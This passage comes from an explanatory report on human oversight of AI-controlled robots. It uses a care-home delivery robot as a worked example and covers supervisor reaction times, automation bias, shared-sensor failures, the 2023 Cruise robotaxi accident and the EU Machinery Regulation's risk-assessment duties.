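The times for noticing and deciding are assumptions, but research on automated cars gives some idea of how realistic they are. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about drivers who take back control from an automated car. Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The review cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, though averages in individual studies ranged from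 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. If the supervisor took 2.72 seconds to notice and decide, the robot would travel 3.4 metres. At 19.79 seconds it would travel 20.5 metres, probably to the other end of the corridor.

The average takeover time also understates what the slowest drivers need, because some take much longer than most. The studies in the review recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds, although drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. Data from real cars can also differ from simulator results. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average.

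A driver sits inside the one car they have to monitor and gets a warning, whereas the care home's supervisor watches several robots and may get none, because a robot that mistakes hot tea for cold detects no hazard to report. The 3.5 seconds in the budget are therefore plausible after an alert but optimistic without one.

### Time to harm decides what a person can catch

Time to harm is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the injury. The table compares hazards at the care home.

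| What goes wrong | Time to harm | Who or what can prevent the injury |
|---|---|---|
| A cup of hot tea slips from the gripper | 0.4 s | A lid or cooler tea, but no person |
| A resident steps out 2 metres ahead of the robot | 2 s or less | The safety controller |
| The robot sets off with an open cup of hot tea for a resident 15 metres away | About 15 s | A care worker or an attentive remote supervisor |
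| The robot leaves tablets on the wrong table | Minutes to hours | A care worker |
| Residents get into the habit of leaning on the arm | Days to months | Care staff, or someone who reviews the robot's records |

If a hazard can injure someone in less than 4.4 seconds, the remote supervisor can't be expected to prevent the injury by stopping the robot. With the open cup 15 metres away, the supervisor has a margin of about 10 seconds, but can easily lose it by looking at another robot first.

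With slower hazards, recognising the problem matters more than reacting quickly. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study how a system behaves over days or weeks and then change the system or the way it is used. A manager who reviews a month's record of protective stops may find that half happened beside the same armchair, and moving the armchair could prevent more accidents than watching the robot pass it.

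### Paying attention to a robot that rarely fails

Gaube and colleagues trace part of the problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks designers couldn't automate, including rare emergencies, but gives them less practice at those tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same argument about modern AI agents. People who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing, yet they have to understand it immediately when it fails.

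According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), research on vigilance also shows that observers miss more signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Suppose a supervisor watches ten robots that each make 40 trips a day and spill one cup in 10,000 trips. There would be one spill about every 25 days, and the supervisor might be off shift when it happened. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that long periods of automated driving can make drivers sleepier and less engaged, especially on monotonous roads.

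Automation bias is hard to remove through training because it is partly reasonable. Sterz and colleagues explain that when a system works reliably, it makes sense for people to attend to other tasks. For example, a nurse who has checked a thousand trays without finding a mistake could have spent that time with residents.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising software agents, several participants checked later tasks more thoroughly after seeing a failure, but only for a short time. Participants also checked less when they were short of time or the stakes seemed low. Checking code is very different from watching a robot, but a nurse on a busy night shift is also short of time. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that training with deliberate errors helps people detect real ones. As an exercise, the home could occasionally put the wrong name on a tray with a glass of water,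 and repeat this regularly because the effect apparently fades.

Experience with robots can make people slower to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel, and the researchers compared the timing with a reference point 10 seconds after the robot got stuck. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants were experienced, so the result is tentative. Waiting is often sensible in an empty tunnel, but it could lead to an injury when the robot is near a resident. Supervisors therefore need clear rules about when to stop the robot immediately.

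### Supervising several robots at once

One person can supervise many robots, at least for a while. *GURU* cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types, but that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

Average workload can make overseeing robots look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a robot learning four handling tasks needed a person's help. On the most demanding task, a person spent 42 seconds helping during a run of 1,365 seconds. From this, the researchers estimated that ten such robots would keep one operator busy 30.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the easiest task. They warn that these averages do not limit how many robots might need help at once. If the robots on the most demanding task asked for help independently of each other, about one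 request in four would come while another robot needed help. Requests in a care home may also come in clusters, because a network fault or a fire alarm could stop every robot in the building.

Dividing the work between two people can help. *HELP* (2026) describes a set-up for training robots in which two people supervise twelve robots. One person only controls robots remotely, while the other walks around, watches the robots, resets their tasks and decides which robot needs the remote operator. The care home similarly combines a remote supervisor with a care worker, but the care worker also has residents to look after.

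*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) compared remote and on-site help. Twenty people worked in pairs with a nursing robot that collected medicines from shelves. One person in each pair helped remotely through a screen, and the other was in the room with a headset that displayed the robot's requests. Both solved Sudoku puzzles until the robot needed help, for example because one medicine was hidden behind another. When the system assigned failures at random, on-site operators fixed 99.2% of theirs within the time limit, and remote operators fixed 40.5%. Matching failures to people's abilities raised the remote operators' rate to 55% and the team's overall rate from 69% to 85%.

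The study supports having someone near the robot, but the 99.2% figure is probably too optimistic for a care home. The participants were about 25 years old on average, and their main task, a Sudoku, was easy to interrupt. A carer helping a resident out of a chair can't stop halfway. In addition, the time limits were for getting the robot working again, which takes much longer than pressing stop.

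### Whether oversight shifts the blame

Critics object that human oversight can make a system look safer than it is and provide someone to blame when it fails. Gaube and colleagues cite two of them. In a 2019 article on "moral crumple zones", M. C. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the designers and the organisation. Ben Green argues in his 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that such policies can create an illusion of control. Sterz and colleagues report that Green examined 41 policy documents and called for evidence that people can oversee a system before rules rely on them to do so.

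In the care home, for example, suppose a resident steps out 2 metres ahead of the robot, the scanner fails to detect them, and the robot knocks them over. The records show that the remote supervisor had the camera image on screen and didn't press stop. The home might conclude that the supervisor was careless, even though the robot would have travelled 4.2 metres before an alert supervisor could stop it.

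Sterz and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had self-control, enough knowledge, and the power to change the outcome. The supervisor lacked that power, so blaming them would be a mistake. This is a good argument against scapegoating, but it doesn't prevent scapegoating, because a court or an employer may define responsibility differently. Sterz and colleagues also warn against treating their definition as a legal one. The supervisor would be better protected if the risk assessment stated in advance which hazards a remote supervisor can't be expected to catch.

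Defenders of oversight can also point to studies, cited by Sterz and colleagues, in which human operators caught mistakes by automated systems, though Sterz and colleagues describe the overall evidence as mixed. Removing the overseer would also leave some hazards with no protection. For example, no sensor on the care-home robot can tell that the tablets on a table belong to somebody else, but a nurse might. The objection is therefore strong where oversight is supposed to prevent fast accidents, and much weaker where people have the time and knowledge to act.

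An experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, shows how the design of a supervisor's screen can affect the supervisor's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch ten videos of a delivery drone. In each video, an alarm sounded after 30 seconds, and ten seconds later participants had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always showed six actions, but for some groups software blocked unsuitable ones, so participants could choose from six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

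Participants with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than the others, but felt less responsible for the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to accuracy or felt responsibility. Designers may therefore be able to remove some bad options without making people feel less responsible. But the restrictions improved decisions only when they left no real choice, and then the person added very little. The software was also perfectly accurate in the first nine videos, which a care home can't expect from its robot.

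The participants weren't drone experts and nobody could get hurt, so their feelings may differ from those of a supervisor after a real accident. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. A remote supervisor whose screen offers only an "approve" button has no meaningful choice, even if they feel guilty afterwards.

### Testing oversight with people

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that the overseer is trained. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect problems and respond correctly.

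Checklists take little effort and find some serious faults, such as a missing stop button. But the care home could pass every check and still have a supervisor who needs 10 seconds to notice that something is wrong. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) compiles ways to verify compliance with the Act. Five of its seven checks on technical robustness and safety are empirical tests, but all seven of its checks on human agency and oversight examine procedures or features, such as whether an operator can take control at any time.

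The care home could test its oversight by staging faults during normal shifts. A colleague might play a resident while the robot brings an open cup of cold water, or the robot might take a wrong turn towards an empty room. The testers would record whether anyone noticed, how long they took and how far the robot travelled. They should also count needless interventions, because stopping the robot can spill a drink or block a corridor. They would learn little about a night shift with ten robots from a quiet afternoon with one, so they should test both.

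If supervisors caught all of 60 staged faults, the home could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about one in 20 similar faults under the same conditions. But staged faults are more common than real ones, which makes them easier to catch. Even spread over 90 days and ten robots, 60 staged faults would occur once in every 600 trips, about 17 times the spill rate of one in 10,000. Supervisors therefore probably miss a larger share of rare faults than the test suggests. They will also be more alert than usual if they know a test is under way, so the home should tell them that tests will happen but not when.

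Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are expensive and need people with expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not apply to another building, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after software updates or staff changes. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by testing with people when the result of a checklist is unclear. For the care-home robot, the manufacturer could run the large study with supervisors from many homes, since it has more money and robots. Each home could then run a few drills, starting with the hazards where it relies on a person to prevent serious injury.

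## How safety measures and human oversight affect each other

In a care home, one team could write the requirements for the robot's safety functions and another the requirements for the people who supervise it. The first team might require the robot to stop whenever someone comes within 80 centimetres, and the second might require a nurse to check it before restarting it. Both requirements are sensible, but together they could mean that a nurse has to check the robot 120 times a day, which few nurses would keep doing for long.

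The argument for deriving safety and oversight requirements together is that each set changes what the other can achieve. Separate lists are easier to produce, because the manufacturer knows the safety functions and the home knows its staff. Deriving them together is worth the extra effort only if the interactions are common and can lead to serious harm.

### When oversight creates a hazard

An emergency stop that cuts power can cause a balancing robot to fall and injure someone. If the stop button is on a humanoid's chest, whoever presses it is within arm's reach of a machine that may fall and weighs about as much as an adult. A button on the wall or on a wireless pendant lets people stop the robot from a safe distance, though the pendant needs a working radio link. Engineers who design how the robot stops therefore also have to plan where people will stand when they stop it.

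Stopping is even harder when the robot is holding a person. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for example to help an elderly person out of bed, and note that current rules for collaborative robots don't cover this. The person would fall if the robot's arms went limp halfway through the lift, and would be stuck in mid-air if the arms locked, so the robot would have to lower them before stopping. This takes several seconds, and a nurse who doesn't expect the delay may think the stop button is broken.

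Delay causes a different problem in remote control. If the supervisor is steering the care-home robot around a puddle, the picture is 0.3 seconds old when it reaches the screen, and each command takes another 0.2 seconds to have an effect. In that half-second the robot travels 50 centimetres at full speed, and a resident walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 80. The gap between them is then 1.3 metres smaller than it looked on the screen, even if the supervisor reacts instantly. Slowing the robot to 0.3 metres per second only reduces the error to 95 centimetres, because most of it comes from the resident's movement. The protective stop therefore has to stay active while the supervisor is driving.

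Some overrides switch off the robot's protection. If someone parks a laundry trolley 60 centimetres from the robot, the robot can't move, because its scanner doesn't distinguish a trolley from a person. A key that disables the scanner would let the robot move within seconds, but if nobody turned the key back, the robot would make the rest of the day's trips without a protective stop. A safer override would work only while someone beside the robot held down a button, so protection would return as soon as they let go. It would also limit the robot's speed to 0.25 metres per second, the limit OSHA sets for an industrial arm when a programmer is within reach.

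The supervisor's connection can also let attackers in. Prather and Keller warn that constant sensing and network access could let people use humanoids for surveillance or maliciously take control of them. The home can reduce this danger by having the robot accept only "stop" and "go to your parking place" over the network. An attacker could then disrupt deliveries but couldn't steer the robot into a resident. The supervisor couldn't steer it around a puddle either, so a care worker would have to mop the floor before the robot could continue.

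### When protection weakens oversight

After the overnight update in the earlier example, the robot passed so close to the armchairs that it stopped at nearly every occupied one. With three stops on each of its 40 daily trips, it would stop 120 times a day, or 840 times a week. If one stop a week had a cause that needed attention, such as a blanket caught in a wheel, staff would find nothing wrong at the other 839. Checking each stop properly takes perhaps 10 seconds, or 20 minutes a day in total, so many people would probably start pressing restart without looking.

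Having the robot keep 1.2 metres from the armchairs again would be better than telling staff to be more careful, which wouldn't help much. If that reduced the stops to four a day, one in 28 would have a real cause, and staff could check them all in less than a minute a day. The distance that the learned model keeps from people is therefore also an oversight requirement, even though the protective stop would prevent a collision at either distance. The robot could instead restart by itself once its scanner no longer detected anyone, but an automatic restart contributed to the forklift death at the water bottling company.

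Protection that works well causes the opposite problem, because people who rarely intervene get out of practice. Good protection can also hide mistakes. Suppose an update makes the learned model drive straight at people, and the safety controller stops the robot every time. The deliveries still arrive and nobody gets hurt, so the supervisor may notice nothing until the scanner fails. The safety controller can reveal the problem by recording every stop and alerting the supervisor when the number rises sharply, for example from four a day to 120.

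Measures that reduce fear of robots may have a similar effect. A robot that approaches slowly and speaks politely is less frightening, but people may also assume that it understands more than it does. Prather and Keller warn that humanoids encourage this overtrust because they look like people, and are especially concerned about health care, elderly care and childcare. This is a reason to test how well staff detect mistakes after changing the robot's voice or manner, even if the change seems cosmetic.

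Some protective measures, such as lowering the robot's speed, make oversight easier. At full speed, the robot takes 15 seconds to reach a resident 15 metres from the kitchen. Slowing it to 0.3 metres per second increases this to 50 seconds, which gives a nurse or supervisor 35 more seconds to notice that it is carrying the wrong cup. If the robot made all 40 daily trips that slowly, the outward journeys would take about 23 minutes longer per day in total, which a care home may be able to accept.

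### When one fault defeats both

Safety functions and supervisors often depend on the same sensors, displays, logs and network. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys safety research on robots and other machines with learned models. It divides these machines into four layers: the physical parts, the operating software, the algorithms that perceive and decide, and the cloud services. It argues that faults rarely stay in the layer where they begin. For example, a false laser signal, whether from an attacker or an unlucky reflection, can hide an obstacle from a robot's sensor and cause a collision.

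Feng and colleagues conclude that assessing cybersecurity separately from functional safety can miss dangers that arise from interactions between software, sensors and motors. The same reasoning applies to human oversight, because the supervisor's screen often depends on the same software and sensors.

The care home's hot tea shows how much this can matter. Suppose somebody puts very hot tea in an open cup on the robot's tray 20 times a year. An automatic check looks for a lid through a camera above the tray and keeps the robot in the kitchen if it finds none. It fails 1 time in 1,000. The remote supervisor looks at the same picture and misses 1 open cup in 10. If the two fail independently, and every open cup that gets through scalds someone, the expected number of scalds is:

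20 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year

That is one scald in 500 years. But steam from the tea can fog the lens. If fog causes all the failures of the automatic check, the supervisor sees a blurred picture whenever the check fails, and might miss 9 open cups in 10. The table also shows the result if fog causes only a tenth of the failures.

| Assumption | Calculation | Scalds a year, one robot | Scalds a year, 500 robots |
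|---|---|---|---|
| The check and the supervisor fail independently | 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Fog causes a tenth of the check's failures | 20 × 0.001 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) | 0.0036 | 1.8 |
| Fog causes all of the check's failures | 20 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 0.018 | 9 |
| Nobody supervises the robot | 20 × 0.001 | 0.02 | 10 |

When the check and the supervisor share a camera and it fogs up, the supervisor prevents only one scald in ten. Even if fog causes a tenth of the check's failures, the expected number of scalds nearly doubles. An assessor who multiplies the two failure rates without asking what the check and the supervisor have in common could therefore underestimate the number of scalds by a factor of nine.

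The figure of 1 in 1,000 may also be wrong, because the manufacturer may have measured it with cups of cold water, which give off no steam. If the check fails 1 time in 10 with steaming tea, the expected number of scalds rises to 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 a year from a single robot. Heat both makes the tea dangerous and produces the steam that interferes with the check, so the check is least reliable when the tea is hottest.

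The supervisor's miss rate also depends on how well the automatic check works. A supervisor with ten robots would see 400 trays a day, but an open cup would get past the check only about once in five years (10 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year). A supervisor who has seen only covered cups for five years would probably miss more than 1 in 10 open ones.

A second camera would help only if steam couldn't also fog it. A switch that detects the lid by touch or magnetism would be better because fog doesn't affect it. The robot could test its lens, for example by looking for a printed mark on the tray, and stay in the kitchen if it can't find the mark.

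Displays and logs need the same scrutiny. If a low battery and an open cup trigger the same yellow symbol, the supervisor may overlook the cup even though the camera and the check both worked. A log that records only completed deliveries won't help a manager find out why the robot stopped 120 times.

### The Cruise robotaxi accident

An accident involving a driverless car, a different kind of robot, shows how an automatic response can leave remote staff too little time to help. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, but it hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again. According to the *Consent Order* between Cruise and NHTSA, the US road safety agency, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

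The second movement was meant to reduce risk. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car over out of traffic or kept it still, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The engineering firm Exponent analysed why the software selected the wrong response, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The software calculated the point of impact from the objects it had been tracking just before the collision. The relevant laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error caused the software to treat that position as unacceptable.

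Exponent found no evidence that broken hardware or a software fault had contributed. The car reached about 12 kilometres per hour before it detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others, and it stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian. Without that detection, it could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

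#### What the remote staff could see and do

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines in the investigation reports. It found that Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car's video and sound within 5 seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the pedestrian. In a Cruise employee's later interview notes, one assistant described seeing her land on the bonnet and being able to "see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Outside investigators from the law firm Quinn Emanuel couldn't confirm these accounts, because one assistant declined an interview and the other didn't reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation couldn't establish exactly what the remote team saw.

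Even if they saw everything, they probably had too little time. The care-home supervisor needs about 4 seconds to see a problem, decide and get a stop command to the brakes. With the same delay, someone who connected 5 seconds after the impact would have braked at 9 seconds, when the car had already stopped. Someone watching live when the car moved off at 1.8 seconds would have braked at 5.8 seconds, when the car reacted to its wheel problem anyway.

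If the car had stayed still until an assistant allowed it to move, the assistant could have taken a minute to look at the cameras. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. A delay of a few seconds in traffic matters less than the possibility that somebody is under the car. Pulling over quickly can keep the car from blocking traffic or an ambulance, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design.

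The remote staff could still have helped after the car stopped. There is no sign that they called the emergency services, but a bystander did within two minutes. When emergency responders arrived, they used the car's connection to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

#### What followed

Cruise was slow to use what its staff had seen and its cars had recorded. It first classified the accident as minor. The 14-second video that the car sent a few minutes after the crash didn't include the dragging. The full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise employees got no notification until 6:28. Until 10 October, nobody at Cruise seems to have asked the remote assistants what they had seen. Koopman criticises the lack of a planned handover between the assistants and the company's crisis team.

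The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later, then recalled the software in all 950 vehicles. With the update, the car would have stayed still after the collision. In 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's first two crash reports had left out the dragging. Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

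Koopman advises readers to assume that the investigation reports, which Cruise paid for, present the company as favourably as possible. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles when the accident happened. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between about 5% and 39%, so Cruise may have been unlucky or may have underestimated the risk.

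The care-home robot could make the same mistake at walking pace. An earlier section suggested a routine that parks the robot by the wall when it loses its connection. If the robot has just knocked a resident over, that routine could drive it over the resident's hand. After any contact with a person, the safety controller should therefore keep the wheels locked until someone who can see the floor around the robot releases them.

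### Independent safety functions or one shared design

Some safety specialists would keep safety functions separate from everything else and give human intervention little or no credit in the risk calculation. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) defends the first part of this position, separating safety from AI. A simple, separate function has a failure rate that engineers can estimate and that stays the same when the manufacturer updates the learned model. A person's miss rate is hard to measure accurately and changes with the shift, the workload and the number of robots. Showing with 95% confidence that a lid switch fails less than 1 time in 1,000 requires about 3,000 tests without a failure. A test machine might finish these in a day, but staging 3,000 faults for a supervisor would take years.

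Crediting supervisors with preventing harm also gives manufacturers an incentive to use weaker safety measures. Suppose the home accepts 0.02 scalds a year. A manufacturer can meet that limit without a supervisor by using a lid check that fails 1 time in 1,000. The risk assessment will show the same figure for a cheaper check that fails 1 time in 100 if it assumes that a supervisor misses only 1 open cup in 10. If the supervisor actually misses 9 in 10, there will be 0.18 scalds a year, or one every five or six years instead of one every fifty. The manufacturer will have saved money on the check, and the supervisor may get the blame.

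The main weakness of this position is that simple safety functions can't prevent every kind of harm. Ullrich and colleagues observe that in many applications engineers can limit an AI system, or replace it with a conventional one at safety thresholds, but that this restricts what the AI can do. If assessors give no credit for a nurse noticing that a resident needs thickened drinks, the home has to ban drinks deliveries or accept the whole risk. The home also has no reason to work out what the nurse needs in order to notice, such as a name on the cup and enough time to read it.

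Supporters of a shared design would therefore give people and automation parts of the same job. Feng and colleagues call for coordinated monitoring and intervention across the whole system, along with hardware safeguards. They define the safety of these machines partly by whether they remain controllable, understandable to people and able to recover from faults, which are also conditions for oversight. The safety function can also give people time. For example, when the robot detects something it can't interpret, it can stop in a safe place and wait for an answer. People can then deal with problems that no sensor could have resolved, without having to react in 2 seconds.

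However, a shared design can fail in more complicated ways. The robot may not recognise when it needs help, and if it uses one camera and one network for everything, it also has the fog problem.

Each side can find support in the Cruise accident. Supporters of independence can point out that the remote staff were too late, and that a simple rule to stay still after every collision would have been safer than a choice based on the car's object tracking. Supporters of a shared design can reply that a person with a clear view has to decide when it is safe to move again, because no simple rule can determine this.

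The two positions can be combined because one is mostly about parts and the other about planning. The safety function can have its own sensor and controller even if the same people write its requirements together with the supervisor's. The safety controller can send its status to the supervisor's screen while accepting only stop commands from the network, so the supervisor can see what the controller is doing but can't switch it off.

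For collisions and other fast hazards, the assessment should not count on the remote supervisor, because there isn't enough time to intervene. For wrong drinks and other hazards that only a person can recognise, the home can rely on a person only as far as drills show that people catch them, and only if that person has information that doesn't depend on the part that failed. If the drills show that staff miss half the wrong cups, the assessment should use that figure, even if it means the robot can't deliver drinks to some residents.

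### When a person and a safety function disagree

People sometimes have good reasons to overrule a safety function, such as when a nurse can see that the object beside the robot is a trolley. But people also make mistakes under time pressure, and a remote supervisor may not be able to see the floor next to the wheels. Feng and colleagues want safeguards that block unsafe commands while a robot is acting. Those safeguards should apply to commands from people as well as from the learned model.

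For a robot that is stable when it stops, a good default is that a command to stop takes priority over a command to move, whoever or whatever gives it. This is because an unnecessary stop usually just delays a task, such as serving tea, while moving at the wrong time may cause an injury as serious as a broken hip. The table applies this rule to the care-home robot and adds exceptions for when staying still is dangerous.

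| Situation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A visitor presses the emergency stop while the robot is driving to its parking place | The robot stops, even if the visitor had no good reason |
| The remote supervisor orders the robot to move, but the scanner detects something close by | The robot stays still, because the supervisor may not be able to see what it is |
| The remote supervisor orders the robot to move, but a care worker beside it has pressed stop | The robot stays still until someone on site releases the stop |
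| The scanner detects a trolley, and a care worker beside the robot can see that nobody is near | The care worker can move it at up to 0.25 m/s while holding a button |
| The stopped arm is pressing a resident's hand against a table | The care worker pushes the arm away by hand |
| The fire alarm sounds while the robot is standing in a doorway | The care worker releases the brakes and pushes the robot out of the way |

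In every exception, the person in charge is beside the robot and can see who might get hurt. The exceptions also work without the learned model, and the last two should work without power. The home can't add these exceptions later by writing a procedure, because the manufacturer has to build in a brake release and joints that people can push.

Letting anybody stop the robot makes it easy to disrupt, but restricting the stop button to trained staff would be worse, because a visitor may be the only person nearby when the robot traps someone. If a bored child presses the button ten times in an afternoon, the home could ask the child's family to intervene or move the robot to another corridor.

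Stopping immediately can increase the danger when the robot is keeping its balance or lifting a resident. In these cases, the stop command has to start a movement to a safe state, such as kneeling or lowering the resident, and the safety controller has to keep the motors powered until the movement is complete. The person who gave the command loses some direct control during the movement. This loss of control is acceptable only if the manufacturer has tested the movement as thoroughly as an ordinary stop and staff know what it looks like.

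### A joint requirements table for hot tea

The care home can use these arguments to write the requirements for one hazard, an open cup of very hot tea. The fog problem is a reason to replace the camera check with a switch in the tray that detects a magnet in the lid. The safety controller keeps the robot in the kitchen with its wheels locked until the switch detects the lid.

The switch isn't enough by itself, because staff in a hurry can defeat it. If the lids don't fit a new set of cups, someone may put a lid on the tray beside an open cup, and the switch will detect the lid's magnet and release the wheels. The switch can't detect this mistake, but the remote supervisor can see it on camera. To keep the supervisor's task manageable, the robot sends a picture of the tray as it leaves the kitchen, and only when it is carrying a hot drink. If the supervisor stops the robot, someone also has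 to collect the tea, or it will stay in the corridor where a resident can reach it.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Very hot tea in an open cup scalds a resident who is sitting 15 metres from the kitchen |
| Safety function | The wheels stay locked in the kitchen until the tray switch detects a lid. It may fail at most 1 time in 1,000, without any credit for the supervisor |
| Oversight task | The remote supervisor checks the picture of the tray, stops the robot if the lid isn't on the cup, and calls the care worker in the lounge to collect the tea |
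| Time available | 15 seconds at 1.0 m/s. The supervisor needs about 4.4 seconds to stop the robot, which leaves a margin of about 10 |
| Shared parts | The safety controller and the brakes, which staff test every morning. The switch doesn't use the camera or the network. If the picture doesn't arrive, the robot stays in the kitchen |
| Evidence | About 3,000 trials of the switch without a failure, including trials with steaming cups. About 30 staged trips with cold water and a loose lid, all caught, to show that the supervisor misses fewer than 1 in 10 under test conditions |
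| Responsible person | The home's care manager, who can stop the robot from carrying tea. The manufacturer's safety engineer supplies the results for the switch |

A change to one row can affect the others. If the resident moves to a chair 5 metres from the kitchen, the robot arrives in 5 seconds and the supervisor's margin shrinks to 0.6 seconds, which is too short to rely on. The home can restore the margin by limiting the robot to 0.3 metres per second on that route, so that the trip takes about 17 seconds. Otherwise the care manager has to assign the check to someone in the kitchen.

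## What the law requires manufacturers to assess and document

The law requires a manufacturer that sells the care-home robot in the EU to assess the robot's risks. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. After that date, dealers can still sell robots that manufacturers had already put on the market under the old directive.

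The AI Act also contains risk management rules, but since July 2026 most of them no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The European Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

### What the risk assessment must cover

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the Regulation's health and safety requirements and follows nearly the same steps as ISO 12100. It puts protective measures in the same order, starting with safer design. These measures must cover the robot's whole foreseeable lifetime, including transport, dismantling and scrapping.

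Under the Regulation, a machine's lifetime starts when it goes on the market or into service. The assessment therefore doesn't have to cover risks to the worker who guides the arm during data collection. But if the model learned from that worker to move too close to people, the assessment must cover that hazard in the finished robot.

The assessment must also cover hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, as an "intended evolution" of the machine's "self-evolving behaviour". For example, if the manufacturer intends the care-home robot to learn faster routes from its past trips, it must consider whether the robot will start passing closer to the armchairs. It is less clear whether the duty covers a new version of the model that engineers train elsewhere and then install, because the robot hasn't changed its own behaviour. The duty doesn't cover changes that nobody could have foreseen.

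The table gives some of the other requirements that matter for AI robots.

| Subject | Requirement in Annex III | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines working together | The assessment includes risks from their interaction | Two robots with a shared route planner meet in a doorway and block it |
| Stress | The design limits psychological stress from sharing a space or interacting with the machine | The robot slows down well before it reaches an armchair |
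| Communication | Where relevant, the machine tells operators what it is going to do and why | The robot announces that it is about to turn |
| Limits on autonomy | The machine stays within its defined task and movement space | The robot doesn't follow a visitor into the car park |
| Learning | Nothing the machine learns may change its settings in a way that could create a hazardous situation | The robot can't shorten the 80-centimetre stopping threshold to save time |
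| Lost connection | Losing the network doesn't create a hazardous situation | The robot keeps hold of the cup |
| Attacks | The controls withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts | The robot ignores commands from a stranger's laptop |

The requirement about a defined task is hard to apply to a robot that takes spoken instructions. If its task is "help the residents", almost anything fits. A list of ten permitted items, like the one suggested earlier for contextual hazards, would give the manufacturer something to test.

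Some requirements protect staff better than residents. The requirement that a robot explain its planned actions applies only to operators, whom the Regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. It therefore covers a nurse who operates the robot but not a resident sitting nearby. The requirement about stress in shared spaces isn't limited to operators, so it can cover the resident too.

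### What the manufacturer has to record

Before selling the robot, the manufacturer has to prepare technical documentation and a declaration that the robot meets the requirements, then attach the CE marking. It must keep the documents available to the authorities for at least ten years. The care home receives the declaration and the instructions, which have to cover foreseeable misuse, remaining risks and any training operators need. The Machinery Regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to give the home the full risk assessment, so the home should ask for the relevant parts in the purchase contract.

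The robot must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software for five years. It must keep data about the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year, so that data may be gone if a family complains 14 months after an accident.

These records are only for showing the authorities that the robot meets the requirements. They don't have to include the learned model's reasons for choosing a cup, because choosing a cup isn't a safety function. A home that wants to investigate wrong deliveries or review the robot's protective stops needs a separate log.

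### Supervising a mobile robot from elsewhere

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III covers the remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery. Where supervision is relevant, the supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and must be alerted to dangerous situations. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see it and its working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working.

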